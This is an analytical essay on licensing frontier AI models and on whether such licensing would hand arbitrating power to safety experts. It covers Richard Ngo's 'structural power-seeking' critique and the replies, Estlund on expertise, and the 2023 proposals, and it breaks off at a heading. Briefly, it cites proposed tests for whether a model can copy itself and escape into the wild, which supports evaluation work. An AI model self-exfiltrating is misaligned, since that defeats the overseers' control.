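# Licensing of frontier AI and the power of safety experts

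## What licensing is, and how to tell who holds the power to decide

Licensing frontier AI means requiring developers to get a public authority's permission before they train or release one of the most capable AI models. Governments already require similar permission for banks, power stations and aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI licensing regime, records that the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the head of RAND, a research organisation, both testified in favour of licensing AI before the US Senate in 2023.

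Much of the dispute over licensing is about the danger of AI and the cost of licensing it, but people also disagree about who would hold power. Somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the people with the skills to judge may be the same people who asked for licensing. Most of them are safety experts, meaning people and organisations, inside or outside government, whose main work is to study or reduce severe risks from advanced AI.

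### Why ask for permission in advance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change over time. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several of the definitions lawmakers have tried. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its top risk tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a provisional threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million.

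Operations are easy to count, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts, which suits a rule about permission. But as LawAI points out, the count is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also let developers build strong models with fewer operations, so someone has to keep updating the threshold, and whoever does so decides which models need permission. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to large developers instead of particular models.

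In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) gives the usual argument for licensing rather than punishing harm afterwards, which is that some harms could be so severe that liability would come too late. A company cannot recall a whole model once it has put it on the internet for anyone to download. A spy or thief can also take a model before its developer releases it, so Smith would not limit licensing to release. GovAI's 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that far more people have the means to misuse such a model than to build one.

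Smith divides frontier model development into three stages, which are assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it. A government could license any of them. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it to customers. Each licence could carry conditions, such as protection against theft, tests for dangerous abilities during training, and monitoring after release.

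A licence is only as good as the test behind it, and Smith himself describes the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) doubt that a government could soon write workable criteria. They warn that the burden of licensing would fall hardest on small developers and could impede useful safety research. They also note that it is hard to say which updates to a model a rule should cover. Developers change their models often, and an authority that required a new licence for every change would have much more power than one that licensed each model once.

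### Licensing and its neighbours

People often use "licensing" loosely for any serious regulation of AI. The quickest way to tell disclosure, registration, audit and licensing apart is to ask what happens when the developer refuses to comply. The definitions below follow Guha and colleagues.

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | What follows if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about the model | Perhaps a fine; the model can stay on the market |
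| Registration | File information with a government body | Perhaps a fine, or a ban that lasts until the developer files |
| Audit | Let an auditor check the model against a rule or standard | Whatever penalty the law attaches to refusing |
| Certification | Obtain a certificate that the model or the company meets a standard | Loss of the benefits tied to the certificate; loss of the market only if the law makes the certificate compulsory |
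| Voluntary testing | Give a tester access by agreement | Nothing, in law |
| Licensing | Apply to an authority and wait for its approval | No lawful training or release |

Licensing also differs from registration in that an applicant for a licence can complete every form and still be refused, whereas a developer that registers has met its obligation once the form is complete. Some writers prefer the term "approval regulation", which *Governing AI R&D* (2025) defines as a framework of licensing and certification that clears a product for development.

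A scheme's name does not reliably show whether it is a licensing scheme. American law uses the term "registration" for pesticides, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before registering it, so the registration is in substance a licence. Voluntary testing can also become licensing in practice. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of the AI company Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold its GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the framework that followed in August as "voluntary" in name only.

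De facto licensing is an arrangement that is called voluntary but in practice prevents developers from releasing a model without official consent. The test is what would have happened to a company that released anyway. Those consequences could come from laws other than a licensing statute. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a full American licensing regime would almost certainly require new legislation, but the government might reach some of the same goals through older powers such as the Defense Production Act and the export rules.

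### What experts do, and what counts as power

Arbitrating power is the power to decide whether a given model may be trained or released. Without licensing, developers hold this power over their own models. Licensing transfers it to someone else, but not necessarily to the experts involved in the process. Experts may make the decision, or they may only write the standard, test a model against it, or advise the authority.

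Writing the standard may be the least technical of these jobs, although it looks like the most technical. A rule against "dangerous capabilities" means little until someone specifies how dangerous, to whom, and compared with what. Guha and colleagues caution that turning such phrases into measurements is not value-neutral. If the standard is exact enough, the official who applies it has almost nothing to decide, and much of the power belongs to the people who drafted it, who may have left years earlier.

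Testers have a different kind of discretion, because they choose the tasks, the tools the model may use and how hard to push it. While methods remain immature, two competent teams can get different results on the same model. Advisers have as much influence as the decision-maker allows. That can be a great deal because, as Smith observes, expertise in machine learning is mostly in industry and academia, and the US federal government lacks it. An official who cannot follow the advice is poorly placed to reject it. Only the person or body that decides has formal arbitrating power.

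This is close to a different worry, regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of a group that it regulates or depends on. People usually suspect the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds AI regulation especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Companies can then promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, which rivals with fewer resources or a different design struggle to meet. Guha and colleagues report that the number of entities lobbying on AI in the United States rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022, and that some companies that favour licensing might gain from it.

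Safety experts could capture a regulator even if they don't work for a company it regulates. *Brainrot* (2026) defines capture to include service to "other special interest groups", and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, stresses that capture need not involve corruption. An agency that hires from one small field, reads that field's papers and relies on its tests could come to share its priorities without anyone behaving badly. But evidence of influence is not enough to show capture. Capture means that the regulator has turned away from the public interest, and an agency that follows expert advice because the advice is sound has not done that.

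Five questions help to locate the power in any particular law, bill or informal arrangement:

1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who tests the model?
3. Who decides?
4. Who can overrule the decision or hear an appeal?
5. Who selects and pays the experts?

Who hears appeals and who pays the evaluators matter as much as who tests and who decides, though they tend to get less attention in debates about licensing. A court that can review only whether an agency followed its procedure leaves the technical judgement with whoever made it, but a court that can strike down the rule itself has the final say. American courts have that power over legislation, and *Governing AI R&D* examines free-speech law, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as possible grounds for such challenges. Guha and colleagues fear that auditors "paid as hired guns" would act as rubber stamps. Dependence on a government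 can also bias evaluators, because one whose contract a minister may end next year has a reason to consider what the minister wants.

### One finding under three regimes

In an invented case, a developer called Halyard wants to release a new model. Kestrel is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Kestrel recruits twenty people with no hacking experience and asks them to break into a copy of a small company's network. One of the ten who work unaided gets in, compared with seven of the ten who have the model's help. The standard in force forbids releasing any model that gives "serious help" with cyberattacks, and Kestrel concludes that this one does.

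Halyard replies that the public version will have a filter that refuses most requests of this sort, and that network defenders could use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do. Both replies have some merit, and Kestrel's trial doesn't settle either one. What follows keeps the people and the numbers the same and changes only the law.

Suppose that no frontier model may go on sale without Kestrel's signature, and Kestrel stops a release by withholding it. Kestrel has measured a break-in rate, but it has also decided that seven in ten is "serious", that the filter is not good enough, and that the benefit to defenders counts too little or not at all. Those are judgements about how much risk a society should accept, and the veto gives Kestrel the power to make them. How final they are depends on the appeal. If a tribunal can order a new trial from another laboratory and replace Kestrel's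 view with its own, the veto is provisional. If the tribunal can check only the paperwork, Kestrel has nearly full arbitrating power, though it can only block releases and cannot oblige Halyard to make one.

Suppose instead that Kestrel reports to an agency, and the agency decides. Officials read the report, hear Halyard, and consult the country's cyber-defence service. They may refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it on conditions, such as limiting access to vetted defenders for the first three months. Kestrel has no vote, and its power depends on what the agency can do with a report it doubts. An agency with its own engineers can run the trial again, but one without them has to take either Kestrel's word or Halyard's, and an official who takes Halyard's will have to justify that choice if an attack follows. Kestrel may therefore have more power over the decision than its formal role suggests.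 The cases in which adviser and agency disagreed are the best evidence of this power. A long record of agreement is weak evidence, because an agency that defers to its adviser and one that happens to share its adviser's judgement produce the same record.

In the last version, the law requires a certificate from any one of several approved private certifiers, and the developer chooses the certifier and pays its fee. Kestrel refuses to certify the model, so Halyard takes it to a competing certifier. That certifier tests the model on better-defended networks, where it makes less difference, and certifies it. Kestrel loses a client, which it could have foreseen when it designed its trial. Kestrel's power is weakest in this version, but a few rule changes would restore much of it. The government could require certifiers to report every refusal, assign them to developers at random, or remove lenient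 ones from the approved list.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes roughly this kind of regime, in which companies must buy regulatory services from private regulators that the government licenses. The government sets the policy priorities, and the private regulators compete to find methods that achieve them. Part of the power then shifts to whoever approves the regulators and can withdraw that approval. If the certificate were optional, Halyard could ignore Kestrel and sell the model without one, though it would forgo any benefits the certificate would have brought.

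### Two questions that run together

Arguments about licensing often confuse whether it would give safety experts power with whether that would be objectionable. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has claimed that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever the motive. Someone could accept this descriptive claim and see nothing wrong with the result, much as most people accept that engineers should have a large say in which aircraft may fly. Someone else could think it would be seriously wrong for safety experts to have such power, but that licensing, as proposed, would give it to civil servants instead.

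The two questions call for different evidence. To find out whether experts would gain power, a reader can check the statute, who appoints whom, and what happened when an expert's view met resistance. Whether the gain would be objectionable depends partly on what the experts would be deciding. Hadfield and Clark hold that many, if not most, regulatory choices about AI are "deeply value-laden" and not technocratic. If they are right, skill at running the Kestrel trial gives nobody special authority to decide how many break-ins a country should tolerate in return for better defences.

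It also depends on who would hold the power otherwise. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in 2026 that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Where no government steps in, formally or informally, the company that wants to sell the model makes the judgement that critics are afraid to give to safety experts.

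## The claim that safety regulation makes safety experts the arbiters, and the replies

A fairly precise statement of the fear of letting safety experts decide comes from inside the field. In July 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, posted a short essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), on AI safety discussion forums. The essay offered constructive criticism of the AI safety community and did not mention licensing. Ngo applied the criticism to regulation only in the comments, during a dispute about something else. The thread also contains several of the best replies available to defenders of licensing.

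### What Ngo claimed

Ngo defines structural power-seeking by its effect on a group's power, regardless of motive, so an unselfish group that is right about what to do can still fit the definition. He leaves motive out because outsiders cannot see it. People who gather power to prevent a catastrophe often do the same things as people who gather it for themselves, and both will say they mean well.

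Many of Ngo's examples are ordinary campaign work. Safety organisations raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and recruit students. They also try to shape the values of AI systems, favour people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, and try to prevent the release of some research and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ngo grants that nobody gets anything done without some of this, but he claims that AI safety does more of it than most other advocacy groups. He says that safety people tend to judge actions by their consequences, and that anyone who reasons that way will notice that power helps with almost any goal. He adds that many of them believe the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan. They also concentrate on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and its subject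 abstract. In the comments he gave the movement's rapid growth as another reason. He provides no figures, so the comparison rests on his impressions, though he knows the field well.

Ngo adds that the wider world resists attempts to gain power, whatever their motive. He lists the backlash that AI safety had already met. Critics attacked developers for withholding models and billionaires for funding the field. Journalists described the field as a kind of conspiracy, AI ethics researchers asked whose values AI would follow, and an accelerationist movement grew up around open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. In his account, people look past the arguments for a policy and consider how it affects the balance of power. He thinks this habit is useful because people who want power often come up with their arguments afterwards.

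One commenter doubted that the resistance is so general, pointing to the Gates Foundation, which has a great deal of money, seeks more from other billionaires and lobbies governments, and to ordinary think tanks, which exist to gain influence. This seems right but incomplete, because people have more reason to resist a licensing authority, which can forbid things, than a foundation, which can only pay for them.

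Ngo also expects the contest to get harder. If AI keeps growing in importance, people who took it seriously early will gain a great deal of power, and once others notice, people who are much better at power struggles will join in. He recommends that safety advocates put more weight on competence and on legitimacy, which they can build by informing the public and creating mechanisms that keep power from concentrating. Competence matters more as the risks become less speculative, because whether an official already worries about AI becomes less important than whether they can respond sensibly to a confusing and stressful situation.

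In a later edit he suggested that the most important step in practice might be to stop believing that it is your job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who believes this, he argued, will want to control everybody who might spoil the plan, and when the control backfires, they will worry more and want more of it. Will Aldred, commenting on the post, proposed instead that safety advocates become better at winning power struggles. He conceded that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree.

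### From power-seeking to licensing

Ngo made the remark about regulation while arguing that power-seeking was common throughout AI safety and not confined to one circle in California. He wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking because, "implicitly or explicitly", they "will make AI safety people arbitrators of which models are allowed". He said that a wide range of safety people support such proposals, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, supports some of the strongest. He repeated a caveat from the post that a structurally power-seeking action can still be a good idea, but has downsides that its supporters may not be tracking.

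With its caveat, the remark is a warning about a drawback, and someone who favours licensing could accept all of it. Ngo did not explain how regulation would put safety people in charge. "Explicitly" might describe a statute that names a safety organisation as the tester or reserves seats for its members, and "implicitly" an agency that merely comes to depend on the field. "Most proposals" looks too broad in either case, since disclosure and registration rules give nobody the power to disallow a model. The remark can apply only to rules that give someone that power, or to penalties that have the same effect.

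### Designing an institution and running it

The dispute began over whether MIRI's former strategy amounted to a plan to take over the world. Participants described the strategy as an attempt to build a controllable AI just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, an organisation that builds websites and venues for the field, replied that proposing an action is different from taking it. If someone asks the US government to prevent dangerous AI, the government gains power and the person who asked gains almost none.

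Ngo thought the debate missed his point. He wanted a label for actions that tend to leave you with a lot of power, because it is very hard to show credibly that you are gathering power for the right reasons, and others will resist you either way. Habryka was not persuaded. He thought MIRI had been designing a blueprint for something like a governance agency that other people would run, which he did not consider much of a bid for power.

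Habryka has the stronger argument on the definition. Ngo was answering a point about motives, but Habryka's point was about who ends up with the power, and under Ngo's own definition that decides whether an action counts. A lawyer who drafts an aviation safety bill does not thereby decide which aircraft may fly. To show that the drafter gains power, Ngo needs the further premise that people who design an institution tend to acquire influence inside it. That is often true, because they know the standard better than the officials who inherit it and are the obvious people to hire or consult. Habryka's reply therefore works best for a designer who leaves the content of the rules to others and then stays away. It works much less well for an organisation that campaigns for mandatory testing and also sells or supplies the tests.

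### Whether there is a community to hold the power

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected to the word "community". The people interested in AI safety include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and he thought them too varied to count as one. He would have accepted the claim about the "Bay Area AI alignment community". Habryka thought even that too broad. He said that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, was barred from funding Lightcone. He thought most of what the effective altruist part of the field did was bad for the world, and he had himself taken steps aimed at getting the effective altruism community to shut down or disappear. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in AI safety came through it.)

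Ngo replied that an Episcopalian may feel deep differences with the Baptists down the road, but a Muslim or an atheist in the same town sees two branches of one thing. He added that people usefully speak of "big tech" as a power base even though its companies compete fiercely. He proposed two tests for whether to treat factions as one group: how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. He thought the quarrels within AI safety were mild compared with those between safety advocates, AI ethics researchers and accelerationists, who use the press and the law against each other. On policy, he said that many of the factions come together to support AI legislation.

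Safety experts' power as arbiters under licensing, though, depends on whether they would make similar decisions in office, not on whether they support the same policy. Two examiners who both believe in licensing can disagree about whether a particular model should get a licence. The thread offers no direct evidence of how similar their decisions would be. If the factions are as hostile as Habryka says, an agency that hired from several of them would have some internal opposition. An agency that hired from only one would have very little, and outsiders might not notice the difference.

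### Whether ordinary influence deserves the name

The commenter Akash thought "power-seeking" was a loaded term for unremarkable behaviour. In his example, Alice goes to a networking event to meet people who might help her get a job in housing policy, and Bob calls this power-seeking. Akash thought most people would find Bob ridiculous, and that a good adviser would tell Alice to go out more if she stayed at home and talked about housing only with her friends. He suspected Ngo of switching between a strong claim, that seeking influence provokes resistance however innocent it is, and a weaker one, that some ways of seeking influence have social costs that safety advocates underestimate. He agreed with the weaker claim.

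Ngo replied that one networking event is not power-seeking, just as one grain of sand is not a heap. But if Alice took every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find, he said, others would notice and think worse of her. He also rejected the modest version. He argued that a skilled individual may gain influence without provoking anyone, but a movement mostly cannot, and that people who think they can avoid the problem by being cleverer are usually fooling themselves. He proposed ways to achieve one's goals with less power.

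Akash's example shows that influence is not objectionable in itself. People who understand a danger ought to tell officials about it, and officials ought to listen to some of them. Ngo never denied this. But licensing differs from what Alice does at her event, because a developer cannot ignore a refusal the way the people she meets can ignore her. Defenders of licensing who use the networking example are therefore justifying only the advice, not the veto.

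Other readers thought Ngo was wrong to single out AI safety. One asked whether it really sought more power than environmentalism, which by the commenter's figures spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023 and had political parties in 90 countries, five of them with a share in government. The commenter put lobbying on AI safety at around $2 million, a number taken from a hostile news article. Ngo had answered an earlier challenge of this kind, which named the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society among others, by saying that he had said "most" advocacy groups, not all, and that he wasn't certain. Spending totals don't settle the matter, since environmentalism is far larger and older, and the comparison depends heavily on whether one counts a movement's total power, its power per member, or how fast it is growing.

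Several commenters also pointed out that Ngo worked for OpenAI and that his post didn't say so at first. He later added a disclaimer. In its strong form, the complaint is that even if Ngo was sincere, OpenAI was trying to gain far more power than any safety group was, it stood to benefit if safety groups lost influence, and much of what he called power-seeking consisted of attempts to restrain companies like his employer. Ngo partly answers this in the post, saying that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, and that he left them aside because people already know this and allow for it.

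Ngo holds that observers are right to look at who gains and to discount stated motives. A reader who follows that advice will discount his post as well, although his employer does not make his argument wrong. The complaint about his employer is stronger when applied to the alternatives to a regulator, because anyone who weakens the case for one strengthens, for now, the position of the companies that currently decide for themselves.

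### Power with limits attached

Collman, who describes himself as a researcher on MIRI's technical governance team and speaks only for himself, accepted much of Ngo's description but rejected the remedies. He did not expect more legitimacy or more competent decision-makers to be enough. He thought success would probably require people with a rare combination of qualities to hold power, in a fairly narrow form. This made him uneasy, and he wanted any gain in power to come with constraints on how its holders could use it later. Without such constraints, he said, the plan amounts to asking for trust now and promising to work out afterwards what the power is for, which he found suspicious.

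Ngo thought Collman had reached this position by misjudging how likely disaster is. He wrote that people who do this seem to themselves to be responding in proportion to an emergency, but look biased to others, because human minds are easily drawn to conclusions that favour seeking power. Collman replied that his strategy depended on why disaster seemed likely, not on how likely it was, and that his own biases pushed him away from seeking power.

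Neither could prove much about the other's biases. Collman's condition is more useful than that dispute because readers can check a bill against it. A statute can limit a regulator to named dangers, end its powers after a few years unless the legislature renews them, or bar its staff from taking money from the organisations that lobbied for it. Collman is among the people most willing to accept such powers, but a proposal that gives an authority wide powers and leaves the limits for later does not meet Collman's condition.

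### Whether the backlash was avoidable

Much of Ngo's advice depends on the idea that a different approach would have met less resistance. His main example was the accelerationist movement. He argued that safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI had played a significant part in turning it from a group of anonymous online enthusiasts into an organised political force. He had seen flags daring the government to come and take people's AI chips, and he knew principled libertarians who had moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed the California bill SB 1047. Akash thought that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any serious safety policy. When Akash asked for more evidence, Ngo said he couldn't think of anything he could easily point to and was relying on impressions from knowing both groups.

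Another commenter offered a simpler explanation for the backlash against environmentalism, that nobody likes new costs. This would also explain much of the resistance to AI licensing, since a company facing months of delay has a reason to object even if it trusts the examiners completely. If costs explain most of the opposition, reassurance about who will run the regulator won't remove much of it.

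Ngo did suggest that advocates could make their proposals less alarming by accepting a rule that would be useless in, say, 20 per cent of the scenarios they worry about, or one that leaves a fifth of the work to other people. He argued that trying to cover the last part provokes a disproportionate reaction. For those who mainly expect danger from large companies or governments, he thought this meant more or less ignoring open-source developers. A commenter objected that open source did not mean small groups of hackers. Meta, one of the largest technology companies, was then the biggest supplier of open models, and its latest one rivalled the best. An exemption for open source would have covered a frontier developer, so an advocate who took Ngo's advice would have needed to base the exemption on size.

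The dispute resumed in 2025 under a later post by Ngo. One participant thought that safety advocates had needlessly polarised people by failing to appreciate worries about the concentration of power, and gave the example of Jeremy Howard, who had attacked the 2023 GovAI paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in defence of open-source AI. Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of the paper who had helped to propose licensing, replied that it had acknowledged Howard's main points, although he agreed in retrospect that it should have said more about centralisation. He still believed there was a good case for some forms of AI licensing despite that worry, and said that anyone who believes this will anger open-source advocates "no matter how nicely your white papers are written".

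He also argued that policy researchers should say what they think is true, admit the limits, and let critics answer, and that compromise can come later. If they begin with the compromise, he argued, nobody hears the full case, and the outcome shifts towards whoever refused to compromise first. His opponent accepted that some anger was inevitable but thought it could have been less intense, and that safety advocates might have found allies if they had paid more attention to politics.

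O'Keefe makes a good case that anger is weak evidence of a mistake. He says less about whether licensing would make safety experts the arbiters. His critics complained that licensing would concentrate power, and he answered that the authors had worried and written about concentrated power for years. That shows good faith, but good faith is irrelevant under Ngo's definition. A licensing regime could also spread power among many companies and still leave one small profession to judge them all.

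A later review under *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* goes further and calls the post basically irrelevant to how AI safety should act. The reviewer accepts Ngo's facts but thinks American voters are so thoroughly split into two camps that any prominent issue will become partisan unless the country adopts something like proportional voting. On this view, safety advocates need public attention to pass laws, and that attention polarises, so a more cooperative manner would have changed little. The reviewer asserts this without testing it on AI. Even if it is correct, it affects only the advice about avoiding hostility, not the question of whether safety experts ought to have a veto over AI models.

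### Does a regulator mean rule by safety people?

Ngo's remark combines several steps: a law creates an authority that can refuse permission; the authority needs people who can judge models; most such people belong to the AI safety community; and the authority hires or relies on them, so their judgement decides what happens. Only the second step follows from the authority's existence, and each of the others could fail.

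A licensing agency could find many of its experts outside AI safety. Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks requires people who understand network security, and testing whether it helps with biological weapons requires biologists. Governments already employ both, and few of them would call themselves AI safety people. The agency could fill its machine learning jobs with former company engineers. But one of Ngo's readers complained that academic computer science had largely declined to take responsibility for the risks. If most qualified people are not interested, a new agency will hire from the minority who are, and that minority has spent years preparing for the job.

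Hiring standards could unintentionally produce the same result. Lukas Gloor, another reader, argued that people who do not take AI risk seriously are somewhat likely to lack important forms of competence, and that this inference gets stronger as the evidence of risk grows. An agency that accepted this argument would end up selecting for agreement with the safety community when it tried to hire able staff. Ngo replied that people who do take the risk seriously typically lack other skills. Someone who is good at taking abstract ideas seriously is often not good at working in a complex, fast-moving environment, which a licensing office would need at least as much.

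Ngo's claim is also in tension with his prediction that, as control over AI comes to seem valuable, people who are far better at power struggles will compete for it. The power to decide which models may go on sale would be among the most valuable kinds. If he is right, safety people might design the regulator and staff it at first, then lose it to political appointees, security agencies or companies with more lawyers. His forecast that regulation "will make AI safety people arbitrators" would then apply to the regulator's early years and quite possibly be wrong about the later ones. This is hardly reassuring for safety advocates, since the regulator would keep its powers after the people who had asked for them were gone.

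The claim that safety regulation makes safety experts the arbiters is therefore plausible for a regulator that starts soon, has few technical staff of its own, and works to a vague standard. It becomes less plausible as those conditions weaken, so it does not follow from the existence of a regulator alone. The political warning applies either way, because people react to the power they expect safety experts to gain, whether or not the experts ever gain it.

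### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that expertise does not give anyone a right to decide for others. By this argument, safety experts would not gain that right even if they became the judges and were better at it than anyone else. Estlund calls the contrary belief the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" To the objection that we obey doctors, he replies that a doctor's right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent, and most people have never consented to the government that rules them, let alone to its advisers.

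He separates authority from legitimacy and holds that a government needs both. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, so that people have a duty to obey. Legitimacy means that the state is morally permitted to issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. If a licensing office refused to license a model, authority would give the developer a duty not to release it, and legitimacy would make it permissible to punish the developer for releasing it anyway. The office would not gain authority or legitimacy just by being right about the model.

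Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as a racist's, do not qualify, but many mistaken views do. His earlier *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) uses economists as the example. Economists may know more about good policy, but the education that made them experts may come with traits that narrow their moral vision, and a citizen can reasonably worry about this without being able to name the traits. The same doubt applies to safety experts. Ngo describes their community as focused on elites with homogeneous motivations, and the science of testing models is young enough that a reasonable person can dispute who the experts are.

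Critics have found this view too demanding or too convenient. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was answering, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test does not block every form of rule by experts, although it also expresses doubt that greater expertise always warrants greater authority. The political philosopher Jason Brennan, whom *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes, agrees that expertise alone does not justify power, but holds that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. A defender of licensing could argue similarly that companies with a product to sell are unfit to be its only judges, without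 claiming anything about the merits of safety experts. That might justify taking the decision away from the companies, but the defender would still have to show who should make it instead.

*Authority and Expertise* reaches a conclusion like Estlund's without using the acceptability test. It argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it is justified only if obeying does not bring back very similar problems. AI licensing may fail this condition. Legislators would hand the judgement to experts because they cannot assess a model themselves, but they would still have to choose the experts. If they cannot tell whether a model is safe, they may also be unable to tell whether an evaluator is competent or merely confident.

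Estlund's argument does not rule out a licensing authority that includes experts. He is mainly concerned with who may make the law and says little about specific institutions. An aircraft inspector can ground a plane because a legislature gave inspectors that power and can take it back. The legislature chose inspectors for their skill, but their power comes from the statute. Safety experts could hold power over AI models on the same terms. When the statute is vague, though, their decisions rest less on what the legislature approved, because they must decide for themselves how much danger the public should accept.

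Estlund's model of a binding decision is the jury trial. A proper verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free a convict because he privately believes the man is innocent. But the verdict binds only because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials much better than chance at finding the guilty. Expert decisions about AI could earn some of the same authority. The legislature would say how much risk is too much, and the testers would report what they measured and how unsure they are. The developer and outside critics could then challenge the evidence, and an official whom voters can indirectly remove would decide and give reasons. It would help if the testers came from more than one of the factions that Habryka and Ngo argued about.

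A licensing authority could not copy a trial completely, because some of the evidence, such as exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen, would be too dangerous to publish. The public would have to take more on trust. Some courts deal with secret evidence by appointing a lawyer with security clearance to challenge it for the side that may not see it. A licensing authority could give the same job to a rival team of testers.

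## The licensing proposals of 2023

Whether licensing would put safety experts in charge depends on details that only a statute can settle, such as who tests a model and who can overrule the refusal of a license. The best-known American proposals of 2023 left these details open. They were a few answers by a company head at a Senate hearing, a long paper by policy researchers, and an outline by two senators. Critics had to infer who would gain power, and most expected it to be the big AI companies.

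### What Altman asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He then asked for safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild, and said that a model should have to pass specific tests before release. Finally, he called for independent audits, so that outside experts, and not only the company and the agency, would check whether a model met the standards.

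Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said that a threshold of computing power would be easiest but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He left the choice to Congress, and he wanted a lighter framework for small companies, researchers and open-source developers.

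Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who would be. Such offers are common in Washington, but Altman was offering to suggest who would regulate his own company, which expected to need a licence.

Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wanted scientifically qualified outsiders to review AI systems for safety before wide release, as with new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, although IBM could easily have afforded a licence. She told Lindsey Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, but when pressed, she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence.

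### Where licensing stood in *Frontier AI Regulation*

GovAI's paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors released in July 2023, became the standard reference for licensing, although little of it is about licensing. The paper proposes three building blocks: processes for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments can see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Licensing appears only under compliance, as the strictest of three options. The milder ones are voluntary certification and a regulator that punishes breaches after they happen.

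Anderljung and his co-authors thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate. They did not think any model then in use had reached that level, and they warned that licensing existing systems could burden developers disproportionately. But they also advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulation, so by their reasoning licensing might soon be justified.

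A developer would need a licence to release a model widely, and would have to keep meeting the standards to retain it. It might also need a licence to train the model, which could require protecting the model from theft and assessing the risks before each training run. The paper suggests covering training because companies use models internally, and test them on small groups, well before any official release. It notes that American law already requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft.

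They also sketched how test results should guide release decisions. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions. If the tests left real uncertainty, the developer would limit who could obtain the model's weights and monitor the model closely for perhaps twelve months. A model with some dangerous uses could be released with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Their example of such a model is an assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture unaided.

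This scheme would give a great deal of power to whoever sorts the models, because the protocol leaves the licensing official little to add. The paper notes that the overall decision should also take account of a model's benefits, which would give the official more to do, but it does not explain how to weigh benefits against a severe risk.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

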